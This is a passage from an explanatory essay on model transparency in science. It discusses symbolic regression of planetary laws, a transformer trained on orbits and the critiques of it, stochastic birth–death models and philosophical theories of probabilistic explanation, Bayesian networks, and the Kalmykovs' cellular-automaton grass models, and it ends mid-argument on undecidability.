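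1. The user supplies data and a list of permitted operations. The data here are each planet's average distance from the sun, a, in Earth distances, and its period, T, in years. The operations might be addition, multiplication and square roots.
2. The program generates many random formulas, such as T = a, T = a + 2 and T = a·a.
3. It adjusts any constants and scores each formula against the data. Jupiter has a = 5.20 and T = 11.86, so T = a predicts far too short a year (5.2) and T = a·a far too long a one (27).
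4. It keeps the better formulas, changes pieces of them at random, swaps pieces between them and scores the results. After enough rounds it may reach T = a·√a, which gives 11.86 for Jupiter.
5. It penalises long formulas, because a long enough formula can fit any finite set of points. The user then tests the winner on data that the search has not used.

A person can read the resulting formula, even if nobody can follow the thousands of discarded attempts. *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a related method that found T²/a³ ≈ 1 from only 13 planets and dwarf planets.

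That formula is still a pattern in the totals and contains no force. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) describes a program that gets from Kepler to Newton in stages. For a planet of mass m on a circular orbit of radius R and period T, the inward force must be F = 4π²mR/T². Kepler's law for a sun of mass M is T² = 4π²R³/(GM), where G is a constant. Substituting this into the force equation gives F = GMm/R², Newton's law of gravitation. The derivation depends on knowing how force affects a body's motion, which isn't in the table of periods and distances.

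With richer data, a machine can find the inverse-square law more directly. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) used the daily motions of 308 asteroids, with 246 for fitting, 31 for validation and 31 held back. The inverse-square law still performed best on the held-back asteroids, and one shared constant predicted their radial accelerations nearly as well as refitting each orbit separately.

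A readable formula can still be wrong. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) recommends testing any recovered expression on conditions outside the data and in limiting cases, and checking its physical units. A law of gravity in which the force does not fade at great distances can be rejected without checking how well it fits the data. Rabiei and colleagues would add non-identifiability as a risk, meaning that several mechanisms may fit the same data, as in the two fields.

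### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's law

Researchers can also apply symbolic regression to another model to find the rule its predictions follow. Vafa, Chang and colleagues did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of a week or six months. The network had 109 million adjustable weights. It received only coordinates, with each axis divided into 7,000 bins, and learned to predict the next position.

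It predicted held-out orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics that it could use on a new task. They trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on small sets of examples and examined how it generalised. In one test they built 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

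In another test they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, using about 10,000 simulated systems. They ran symbolic regression on its predictions, allowing addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses. Newton's law is easy to write with those pieces. The search never found it in five attempts, each on a sample that the paper calls a galaxy. One attempt returned

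F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m₂)

where r is the distance between the bodies and m₂ one of their masses. Another returned cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). As a check, the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force by averaging the two most similar known cases, and symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

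The experiment shows that near-perfect prediction of orbits does not guarantee a usable law of force. But people have sometimes read too much into the strange formulas. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it made up a different law for each galaxy. But the galaxies were random samples of 1,000 points from one test set, and the fine-tuned network did not change between them. At least some of the variation must therefore come from the sampling and the search. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, which never exceeded a thousandth, then cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) is practically a constant. The sensible reading is that the predictions followed no short formula, so the search returned whatever scored best.

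The task was also harder than it sounds, because the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier star hardly depends on that mass. The coordinates therefore carry little information about it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two true force values from every test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ. The failure seems real, but the evidence comes from one network, trained and tested in one way.

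### What later work found

Sometimes the data fit more than one law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares Newton's inverse-square attraction with a spring-like pull that gets stronger with distance. In units where both produce an acceleration of 1 at radius 1, an object that starts there with sideways speed 1 follows the same circle at the same speed under either law, so even an endless, perfect recording could not distinguish them. Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 would distinguish them, because its initial acceleration is 1/4 under Newton's law and 2 under the other. This ambiguity can't fully explain the transformer's failure, since its training data included elongated orbits of many shapes.

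Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. Because space was divided into 7,000 bins, neighbouring positions started out as unrelated symbols, and the released network had only partly learned which bins were close together. They trained new networks on continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation, and varied how much of the past each one received as input. They then looked for physical quantities in the networks' internal activity using linear probes, which try to estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of that activity.

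| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given a longer history of positions encoded something like Kepler's geometry, and it predicted better. This counts against the hope that better prediction will lead by itself to deeper laws. The success with two positions is less surprising than it looks, because over a short interval the next position is roughly twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the acceleration. A network that is given two positions and predicts well therefore has to compute something close to the force.

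Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, dispute the original finding more directly, arguing that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the network's weights, and a linear probe's force estimates for unfamiliar systems correlated at 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's internal representations of speed and distance, perhaps because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass.

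This is good evidence that the network contained more information about force than the 2025 test suggested, but it does not show that the network had found Newton's law. The probe's average error was still about 25%, and the formula that Internò and colleagues extracted has a 1/r² term plus a leftover function of distance and mass.

A probe can also find information that a network never uses. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict a pendulum's motion and could read the pendulum's energy from its activity almost perfectly. When they overwrote that energy signal with the value from a different swing, the prediction hardly changed. They found the same for the energy of an orbiting body, though the probe was less accurate. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that four of six networks with random, untrained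 weights passed a probe threshold that the researchers had previously relied on. Internò and colleagues compared their probe with one on the raw coordinates, which reached a correlation of only 0.45, so their result isn't an accident of that kind. But nobody has yet shown that the orbit network used the force signal to make its predictions.

Adding physics to the training can help. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, improved a similar network's orbit forecasts by training it to output angular momentum as well, which stays constant along an orbit. By contrast, *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five network designs on eight kinds of physical system and found that neither scale nor pretraining consistently made them robust to unfamiliar conditions.

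None of these orbit networks could choose what to observe. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model a table of positions with ten known force values and asked for the rest. The models also did poorly, although they weren't told that the numbers were forces. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), by contrast, a language model runs experiments in a simulated world and has to write down the law it finds. In one example, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 could run up to 16 rounds of experiments. It proposed an attraction that falls off as 1/r rather than Newton's 1/r², and wrote the law as a few lines of code that anyone can read and test against a new experiment.

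## Stochastic models, which explain probabilities and not single outcomes

The logistic equation predicted 7.2 plants in the field at time 4. A birth–death process instead counts whole plants, each of which reproduces or dies at random times.

Suppose one plant arrives in a large empty field. In any very short time h, each living plant has a probability of 0.6h of producing a new plant and 0.4h of dying, regardless of its age or of what the other plants do. A computer can simulate this in three steps:

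1. Wait for the next event. With n plants, births come at a rate of 0.6n and deaths at 0.4n, so the average wait is 1/n.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.6, the event is a birth. Otherwise it is a death.
3. Add or remove a plant, and go back to step 1 unless the field is empty.

The table shows two runs. It omits the waiting times, which don't affect whether the line survives.

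| Event | Draw in run A | Plants in run A | Draw in run B | Plants in run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | | 1 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 2 | 0.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.19 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.13 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.81 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 3 | 0.44 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.38 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.06 | 7 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 | 8 |

The line in run A dies out at the ninth event. The line in run B keeps growing and never dies out.

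### A growing average and a dying line

On average, N plants gain 0.6N and lose 0.4N per unit of time, so the average population follows dN/dt = 0.2N and grows as e^(0.2t). Even so, most lines die out. To see why, let q be the probability that a line with one founder eventually goes extinct. With probability 0.4 the first event is a death and the line is over. With probability 0.6 it is a birth, which leaves two plants. Each of them now founds its own line, and both lines have to fail, which has probability q². So

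q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. We can find which one is q by substituting 0 into the right-hand side, then substituting each result in turn, which gives 0.4, 0.496, 0.548, 0.580 and so on. These are the probabilities that the line has died out after one, two, three and four rounds, if every living plant goes through one event per round. They rise towards 2/3 and never pass it, so q is 2/3. Whenever the birth rate exceeds the death rate, q is the death rate divided by the birth rate, here 0.4/0.6.

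A standard formula gives the probability of extinction by time t, which is 0.4(e^(0.2t) − 1)/(0.6e^(0.2t) − 0.4).

| Time | Average over all runs | Runs already extinct | Average over surviving runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 56% | 6.2 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 63% | 20 |
| 20 | 55 | 66% | 162 |

The growth equation gives only the first of these averages, and it doesn't show the extinctions because it contains only the difference between the birth and death rates. The same average curve describes a species with a birth rate of 0.2 and no deaths, which never dies out, and one with a birth rate of 5.2 and a death rate of 5.0, in which 96% of lines die out. A gardener can also use the stochastic model to decide how many plants to start with. The lines of ten founders all die out with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%.

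The growth equation's prediction is worse when space is limited. Suppose the field has 300 spots and a seed grows only if it lands on a free one, so each plant's birth rate is 0.6(1 − N/300). The growth equation is then logistic, with r = 0.2 and K = 100, and predicts that the population will climb to 100 and stay there. In the stochastic version, about 67% of lines still die out early, because crowding hardly matters while there are few plants. The others hover around 100. The average over all runs therefore settles a little above 30, which differs from both the equation's prediction and the number of plants in almost any actual field. In the very long run every line dies out, since enough bad luck can kill any number of plants, but at these rates that takes billions of units of time on average.

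The model still leaves much of any single run unexplained. After the fourth event, both fields had three plants and the same birth and death rates. The next event was a death in run A and a birth in run B, and the only reason in the model is that the random draw was 0.63 in run A and 0.25 in run B. The model leaves out the physical causes that would affect a real plant, such as a slug or a dry week.

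### What a probability can explain

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a model like this explains run A or run B at all. Hempel held in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that an explanation is an argument that gives us grounds to expect the event. In the strictest form, we deduce the event from general laws and particular facts. For example, a crystal of rock salt turns a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt and all sodium salts do that. Scientists can also deduce one statistical law from others, as in the derivation of 2/3 from the birth and death rates.

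Explaining a single chance event requires a weaker kind of argument than deduction. Hempel's example is a patient, John Jones, who recovers from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. Nobody can deduce his recovery, because penicillin sometimes fails, but it works so often that his recovery was practically certain. Hempel called this an inductive-statistical explanation, which requires the outcome to be highly probable.

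By this standard, the model does not explain why run B survived, because survival had a probability of only 1/3. It partly explains why run A went extinct, because extinction had a probability of 2/3, which is higher but still far from practical certainty. However, Hempel also wanted each case placed in the narrowest relevant class that current knowledge allows. Someone who knows that run A had three plants after four events will put its probability of extinction at (2/3)³, about 30%. Extinction is then no longer the expected outcome, so the model does not even partly explain it.

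Jeffrey (1969), in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference*, objected to the demand that an explanation make its outcome highly probable. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, quotes him as saying that the explanation is the same whatever the outcome, namely that the process is stochastic and follows a particular law. On this view we understand run A and run B equally well. Jeffrey accepted Hempel's arguments only for outcomes so probable that we can treat them as certain. Railton saw no good reason for this exception. He imagined a truly random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black, and asked why we should be able to explain a stop on red but not one on black.

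Salmon (1971) also challenged Hempel in *Statistical Explanation*, showing that high probability isn't enough for an explanation. Taking vitamin C doesn't explain why someone gets over a cold within a week, because almost everyone does so with or without it. For Salmon, an explanation lists the factors that change the probability of the outcome, and divides cases by these factors until further division makes no difference. These factors can even make the outcome less probable. In his example, players toss two crooked pennies equally often, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the second penny lands heads, learning which penny it was lowers the probability of heads from 50% to 10%, but Salmon still counted this as an explanation.

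The same can happen with plants. Suppose half of all founders belong to a stronger strain with a birth rate of 0.8, whose lines die out half the time. A founder picked at random then has a 5/12 chance of starting a line that survives. If the founder of run B belongs to the weaker strain, its chance drops to 1/3, but Salmon would say that citing the strain still helps explain why the line survived. If there is only one strain, dividing the founders into groups doesn't change their chances, and the two rates explain both runs.

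Railton kept Hempel's deduction but changed its conclusion. His main example is a uranium nucleus that emits an alpha particle. In classical physics the particle doesn't have enough energy to escape, but quantum theory gives it a small probability of getting out. Railton's explanation derives that probability from the theory, deduces that this nucleus had it, and then adds in parentheses that the nucleus did decay. For the plants, it would run:

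- Every line with one founder and these rates has a 2/3 probability of dying out.
- This line had one founder and these rates.
- So it had a 2/3 probability of dying out. (And it did.)

For run B, only the words in parentheses change. Railton thought this was all anyone could ask, because asking why one possibility came about and not the other is asking for "chances without chance".

Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, accepted most of the critics' points but still held that an explanation must make the explained event probable.

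Jeffrey, Salmon and Railton each give the same facts for both runs, so none of them can say why run A died out when run B did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* raises the more radical possibility that statistical theories explain only the probabilities and not the individual outcomes. This seems to describe the birth–death model best. The model explains well why two lines in three die out although the average grows, but for a single run it can at most show how the result was possible. That is still useful, and it is enough for Calder and colleagues, who require only that an explanatory model give a possible causal chain from a set-up to its consequences.

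### Does randomness make a model less transparent?

Kalmykov and Kalmykov class a model by Silvertown and colleagues as grey-box because its rules are stochastic. In the model, five species of grass compete on a grid. The Kalmykovs class it this way even though it is very similar to their own white-box models and the rates at which one grass invades another come from experiments.

A stochastic rule is no harder to read than a deterministic one. "This grass takes over a neighbouring square with probability 0.3" is a complete instruction, and anyone can check the number against the experiment. A reader can't predict a particular run from the rules, but a computer can repeat it exactly, because most simulations replace real randomness with a formula that turns one number into the next, starting from a number called the seed.

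The draws in runs A and B came from a very small generator of this kind. It multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Dividing each result by 16 gives the draw. Run A uses a seed of 7, and its first five numbers are 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10. Run B uses a seed of 9, and its first five are 0, 3, 2, 13 and 4. The numbers repeat after sixteen draws, and each cycle contains ten births and six deaths, so run B gains four plants per cycle and can't die out. Ten of the sixteen possible seeds lead to extinction, which is surprisingly close to 2/3 for such a crude generator. Serious simulations use generators with far longer cycles.

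So whether the program is stochastic depends on whether the seed counts as an input. If it does, the program is deterministic, and anyone can trace run A from beginning to end.

Seeds are also a problem for Railton's account, which covers only real chance. "If something does not happen by chance," he wrote, "it cannot be explained by chance." Run A's extinction didn't happen by chance, because it can be deduced from the seed and the rules. That deduction meets Hempel's strictest standard for an explanation, but it doesn't explain anything about plants, because no feature of the field corresponds to the seed value of 7.

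The Kalmykovs' objection makes more sense if it concerns what the random numbers stand for. *Probability and Chance*, an encyclopedia entry, distinguishes physical probability from epistemic probability, which measures a person's confidence. If forecasters make a mistake, people may be confident that a hurricane is coming when its physical probability is very low.

In an example from Railton, 99% of patients with infectious mononucleosis get swollen glands. The exceptions might be genuinely random, or those patients might have some undiscovered condition that prevents the swelling. The 99% would be a law of nature only if the exceptions were random; otherwise it would just reflect how many people have the condition.

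The death rate of 0.4 could hide something similar. Suppose half of all founders land in the sun, where the death rate is 0.2, and half in the shade, where it is 0.6. Offspring stay on the same kind of ground as their parents, and the birth rate is 0.6 everywhere. Lines in the sun die out with probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. Lines in the shade always die out eventually, because the birth rate there does not exceed the death rate. The overall probability of extinction is again 2/3. An ecologist who records only which lines eventually die out can't distinguish this field from one where every plant has a death rate of 0.4. But if she maps the shade, she can explain part of what is treated as chance in the simpler model.

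Salmon contrasted radioactive decay with paresis, a disease that affects only people with untreated syphilis, and few of them. Doctors may one day find out what sets those few apart, but as far as physicists know, now as in Salmon's time, uranium atoms do not differ in any way that affects when they decay. A random step in a model of decay may therefore leave nothing out, while one in a model of grass almost certainly stands for weather, soil and slugs.

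This supports part of the Kalmykovs' case, since Silvertown's invasion rates do summarise causes that the model doesn't show. But replacing a probability with a fixed rule doesn't add those causes to the model. In the Kalmykovs' own model, a free site always fills if there is a living plant in its neighbourhood, and this rule also leaves out the slugs. Their starting conditions involve chance too, because they place the first plant at random over many runs. On grids with a border, its position changed how the population grew. A scale that gives every model a lower score for randomness will also give a lower score to a good model of radioactive decay, where the randomness is accurate.

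### A probabilistic inference done by hand

Reasoning with probabilities in a Bayesian network can be as easy to check as a sum. The network consists of variables connected by arrows that never form a loop, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

Suppose a gardener finds her only plant dead and wonders whether there are slugs in the garden. Her network has three variables, with arrows from frost and slugs to a dead plant. From earlier seasons, she puts the probability of frost at 0.1 and of slugs at 0.3, and she treats the two as independent. The third column below gives her probability of a dead plant for each combination of frost and slugs.

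| Frost | Slugs | Probability that the plant dies | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.027 |
| yes | no | 0.8 | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.056 |
| no | yes | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.162 |
| no | no | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.126 |

The four results add up to 0.371, the probability that the plant dies for any reason. The two rows with slugs add up to 0.189. So the probability of slugs, given that the plant is dead, is 0.189/0.371, or about 51%, up from 30% before she looked. Statisticians call this updated figure the posterior probability.

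If a neighbour then tells the gardener that there was a frost, only the top two rows still apply, and the probability of slugs falls to 0.027/0.083, about 33%. The frost accounts for the dead plant, so she has less reason to suspect slugs, even though frost doesn't drive slugs away in this model. She can point to the rows she used, and anyone who disagrees can dispute a particular number. But the work grows quickly as causes are added, and with twenty possible causes instead of two, the table would have over a million rows.

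The 51% is the probability that slugs were present, not that they killed the plant, which might have died anyway. The table also can't justify the arrows by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that very different causal structures can produce the same statistical pattern. If wet ground brings both slugs and moss, the data can look the same as if slugs made the ground wet and the wet ground then grew moss. The gardener rejects the second network because she knows that slugs don't make ground wet, which she couldn't have learned from those data.

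## Deterministic rules on a grid, where every event can be seen

The Kalmykovs' grass model involves no chance once the first plant is in place. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states and all update together by one rule that depends only on nearby cells. The 2015 version consists of a lattice, a list of states, a neighbourhood and a set of transition rules.

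The lattice is the field. Each site on it is a patch of ground with room and resources for one shoot of grass, and is always in one of four states:

- **free**
- **occupied** by a living plant
- **regenerating**, while the remains of a dead plant decay and the soil recovers
- **boundary**, which never changes and which no plant can occupy.

The neighbourhood determines where a plant can put its offspring. The hexagonal neighbourhood includes all six adjacent sites and represents a grass that spreads aggressively, such as creeping red fescue. The "tripod" neighbourhood includes only three of them and represents a grass that spreads more moderately, such as Kentucky bluegrass.

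The transition rules are short:

1. A free site becomes occupied if at least one neighbouring site holds a living plant. Otherwise it stays free.
2. An occupied site always starts regenerating at the next step, because every plant lives for exactly one step.
3. A regenerating site becomes occupied if at least one neighbouring site holds a living plant. Otherwise it becomes free.

### Growing a field by hand

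Suppose one plant stands in the middle of a large, empty hexagonal grid. The six sites around it are ring 1, the twelve sites around those are ring 2, and so on, and each ring has six more sites than the last.

At step 1 the first plant dies and its offspring fill ring 1. At step 2 the plants in ring 1 die, and their offspring fill ring 2 and the centre, which has finished regenerating. At step 3 the plants in the centre and ring 2 die, and their offspring fill rings 1 and 3.

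| Step | Where the living plants are | Living plants | With no crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | centre | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | ring 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | centre and ring 2 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 36 |
| 3 | rings 1 and 3 | 6 + 18 = 24 | 216 |
| 4 | centre, rings 2 and 4 | 1 + 12 + 24 = 37 | 1,296 |
| 5 | rings 1, 3 and 5 | 6 + 18 + 30 = 54 | 7,776 |

The last column comes from a comparison model in which every plant leaves six offspring and none of them compete for space. The trace shows why the grid has fewer plants. At step 2, the six plants in ring 1 could have had 36 offspring. Six of these would be in the centre, where only one can live. Another twelve would be in ring 1 itself, where the ground has to regenerate. The remaining eighteen have to share the twelve sites of ring 2.

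The S-shaped curve follows from the same rules. Growth speeds up at first because each new ring is longer than the last. It slows when the outer ring reaches the edge of the field, because the only free ground left is in the corners. Once the corners are full, neighbouring sites that filled one after the other keep refilling each other, so every site holds a plant at every second step. On a field of 2,500 sites, any two consecutive counts then add up to 2,500, and the population levels off at about half the number of sites.

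The modeller sets the carrying capacity only indirectly, by choosing the size of the lattice and the length of each state. Unlike the logistic equation, the model shows why the population has the ceiling it does, and how plants turn over once the field is full. At each step every living plant dies, and offspring from neighbouring sites replace it.

The early part of the curve also differs. Logistic growth is almost exponential at first, but in the automaton the number of plants after t steps is roughly 1.5 × (t + 1)². This is much slower than exponential growth because only plants near the edge of the patch have free ground beside them. An ecologist could find out which description is closer by counting shoots in a young patch of grass.

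### Changing the field

Kalmykov and Kalmykov ran the automaton on square lattices with sides of 3, 8, 23 and 98 sites. Some lattices had a boundary, and others were closed into a torus, so that a plant on the right-hand edge has neighbours on the left-hand edge. They ran each set-up 100 times with the first plant in different places. Its position made a difference only on the bounded lattices, where a wave of plants that starts in a corner has further to go than one that starts in the middle. On a torus, every site has the same surroundings.

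They also followed four runs on a lattice of 50 × 50 sites in detail.

| Sites a plant can reach | Edge | Shape of the growth curve | Final plateau reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| six | torus | S-shaped, levelling off quickly | step 32 |
| six | boundary | S-shaped, slowing sharply at step 25 when plants reach the edge | step 49 |
| three | torus | two S-shapes, one after the other | step 98 |
| three | boundary | S-shaped, with a very long slow phase | step 72 |

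The double S-shaped growth curve isn't obvious from the rules. With the tripod neighbourhood, a plant's descendants need three steps to get back to its site, so each site holds a plant only one step in three and the spreading wave leaves gaps. On the torus, waves that have travelled all the way round arrive out of phase with the plants already there and fill the gaps, starting a second period of growth at step 53.

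The waves arrive out of step because the torus has sides of 50, which is not a multiple of 3. If this explanation is right, they would arrive in step on a torus with sides of 48 or 51, and there should be no second rise. On the bounded lattice the waves can't go round, and the population never exceeds 834, a third of 2,500 rounded up.

But a real field isn't a torus, as the Kalmykovs acknowledge. In their 50 × 50 runs, the double S appeared only on the torus, so using that result to explain a double S in a real meadow would be risky.

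### Competitors that never meet

The Kalmykovs' most ambitious claim concerns the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two species can't coexist indefinitely in a uniform habitat if they depend on the same scarce resource. Yet forests and grasslands contain many similar species, and ecologists have argued for decades about how they coexist.

Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2012), in *A mechanistic verification of the competitive exclusion principle*, added a second species to the automaton. The two species are identical except that the stronger one always wins when both could occupy the same site. Each plant puts its offspring two sites away, leaving gaps. In 20,000 runs on a 26 × 26 torus, each starting with one randomly placed plant of each species, both species survived about 75% of the time. On lattices with an odd number of sites per side, the stronger species always eliminated the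 weaker. The Kalmykovs attribute coexistence to waves of plants that pass through each other's gaps like solitons, which are waves that keep their shape after a collision.

Offspring always land zero or two rows away and zero or two columns away. On a torus with an even number of sites per side, the descendants of a plant in an even row and an even column therefore stay in even rows and even columns. Such a torus is four separate, interleaved fields, and no plant can spread from one to another. Two plants placed at random start on different fields three times out of four. If the side is odd, a wave that goes once round the torus comes back on a different field, which joins the four fields into one.

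| Outcome on the 26 × 26 torus | Reported | Expected from four separate fields |
|---|---|---|
| Two species, both survive | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Three species, all survive | 38.4% | 37.5% |
| Four species, all survive | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| Four species, at least three survive | 66.0% | 65.6% |

The close agreement leaves little for wave collisions to explain. The species coexist because they never compete for a site.

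The Kalmykovs would accept part of this, since they say coexistence depends on avoiding direct conflict. They also restate the principle so that exclusion follows only if the weaker plants always meet stronger ones and lose. But they claim their model also violates earlier versions of the principle, including one by the ecologist M. W. Palmer. They quote Palmer's conditions, one of which is that the species have the opportunity to compete. Species on separate fields don't have that opportunity, so the model isn't a counterexample to his version.

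The four fields in these runs can be found only by reasoning about odd and even numbers, not by watching. Every birth and death appears on the screen, but someone watching would naturally see two waves passing through each other.

*A solution to the biodiversity paradox by logical deterministic cellular automata* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2014) gives a second argument, in which offspring land on adjacent sites and the two species do share a border. It uses plots of only two to four sites. A single row can reproduce the four outcomes it describes. Here S is a plant of the stronger species, W is a plant of the weaker species, and a dot is a free site.

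| Start | What happens |
|---|---|
| S · W | S takes the middle site, and then the whole row |
| S · · W | each takes the free site beside it, then returns to its end, and this repeats for ever |
| S W · | S has nowhere to put offspring and dies out, and W takes the row |
| S W | neither has a free site, and both die out |

The second row proves that two such species can coexist in the model. They coexist because all plants die at the same moment, so the two species always need different sites. With one more free site (S · · · W), both species could fill the middle site at step 2. The stronger takes it, because it wins every contested site, and the weaker is extinct by step 3. The Kalmykovs conclude that nature rarely meets the strict conditions for exclusion, which they present as the solution to the biodiversity paradox. That may well be true, but Palmer had already concluded something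 similar, that more species can coexist the more his conditions are broken.

### Two requirements for a white box

In *Manifesto for transparent mathematical modeling*, Kalmykov, Kalmykov and colleagues set two requirements for a white-box model. Operational transparency means that the modeller builds the system from specified basic elements and controls their states and relations. Semantic transparency means that the model's concepts are explicit and come from a general theory of the subject. In their models, the automaton is meant to provide operational transparency, and the theory semantic transparency.

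Their theory of ecosystems treats a plant and its patch of ground as one unit, which works like a heat engine running between the hot sun and cold space. Its cycle of states comes from a 1946 model by Norbert Wiener and Arturo Rosenblueth of how impulses spread through heart muscle. In that model, a piece of muscle is at rest, then excited, then unable to respond until it recovers. In the same way, a patch of ground is free, then occupied, then regenerating.

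A program can be operationally transparent and still explain nothing about nature if its rules are arbitrary. Kalmykov and colleagues put the Game of Life, an automaton, in this category and compare it to abstract art, although they based their own code on a Game of Life program.

Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2015) also make a much stronger claim, that they see no other way to a specific and holistic mechanistic understanding of complex systems. *A white box solution to the black box problem of AI* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2024) extends the approach to artificial intelligence.

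The mechanical watch, their own standard for a white box, counts against this. It has wheels of different sizes and a spring that unwinds continuously, not a grid of identical cells, but a watchmaker can still follow the motion from the spring to the hands.

A model of plants also doesn't need a grid. A program could store every plant's exact position, list each plant's neighbours within reach and apply the same if-then rules, and anyone could trace every event. The Kalmykovs might reply that this is a cellular automaton on an irregular lattice. But if any set of parts with fixed rules counts as an automaton, the claim is true by definition and gives no reason to prefer grids. Anyone who knows the random seed can trace even a stochastic model, such as the birth–death simulation.

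### Visible rules can still be wrong

The theory also leaves important choices open, such as how many steps a patch of ground needs to recover. If it needs two steps instead of one, the first plant fills ring 1, and ring 1 fills ring 2, but by the time the centre has recovered, the plants in ring 1 are dead and can't refill it. The same happens at every other site. A single ring of plants moves outward, growing from 6 plants to 12, 18 and then 24, and leaves empty ground behind it. The population goes extinct when the ring reaches the edge of the field.

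So with one extra step of recovery, the population goes extinct instead of growing along an S-shaped curve. Kalmykov and colleagues report a similar collapse in another of their models as recovery takes longer. A reader can work this out with a pencil, which is a real advantage of such models. But to know which version describes grass, someone still has to measure how long the soil takes to recover, and check whether shoots live for one season or several and whether they die together.

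The 2015 paper compares the automaton with a model of unlimited growth rather than with field counts, and says that imitating lawn grasses was not the main goal.

A reviewer raised the same worry before publication. According to PeerJ's *Review History*, the journal obtained only one full review, and that reviewer did not recommend publishing the original version. The reviewer accepted the value of white-box models but warned that if the mechanistic details are unknown, "white models risk becoming computer games without relevance for the real problem". The reviewer also couldn't understand the claim that the model "hyper-logically provides automatic deductive inference". A second reviewer submitted no report but told the editor that he questioned what concrete results had emerged. The editor asked for major revisions and accepted the revised paper without sending it for further review.

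In the published version, the Kalmykovs say that a model may have little relevance if its rules don't come from the first principles of its subject. This is a fair answer only if the first principles are right. Nobody outside the group seems to have tested the automaton against real grass. The Kalmykovs wrote four of the seven most recent works listed in PeerJ's *Citation sources* for the paper, and a fifth simulates corrosion in a copper-nickel alloy.

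### Questions that no method can answer

When the rules are exactly right and every event is visible, there may still be questions about the system that no general method can answer. The best-known examples are two automata with even simpler rules than the grass model.

The British mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. Each cell of a square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Three live cells in a row, for instance, alternate forever between a row and a column.

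Rule 110 needs only a single line of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell is 1 at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1 now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1, in which case it becomes 0. The name comes from a numbering system introduced by the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram. Starting from a single 1, with zeros on both sides, the rule gives:

| Step | Cells |
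|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 |

Both automata can compute anything a computer can, given a suitable starting pattern and unlimited space and time. Berlekamp, Conway and Guy showed this for the Game of Life in *Winning Ways for Your Mathematical Plays* (1982). They used gliders, small patterns of five live cells that move diagonally across the grid. A stream of gliders can represent binary data, with a glider for each 1 and a gap for each 0, and collisions between streams can act as the logic gates of a computer. Matthew Cook proved the same for Rule 110 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004), also with moving patterns that collide, though his construction needs an infinite repeating background.

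This power has a price, which one can derive in five steps:

1. Suppose someone had a program H that could tell, for every program and every input, whether the program would eventually stop.
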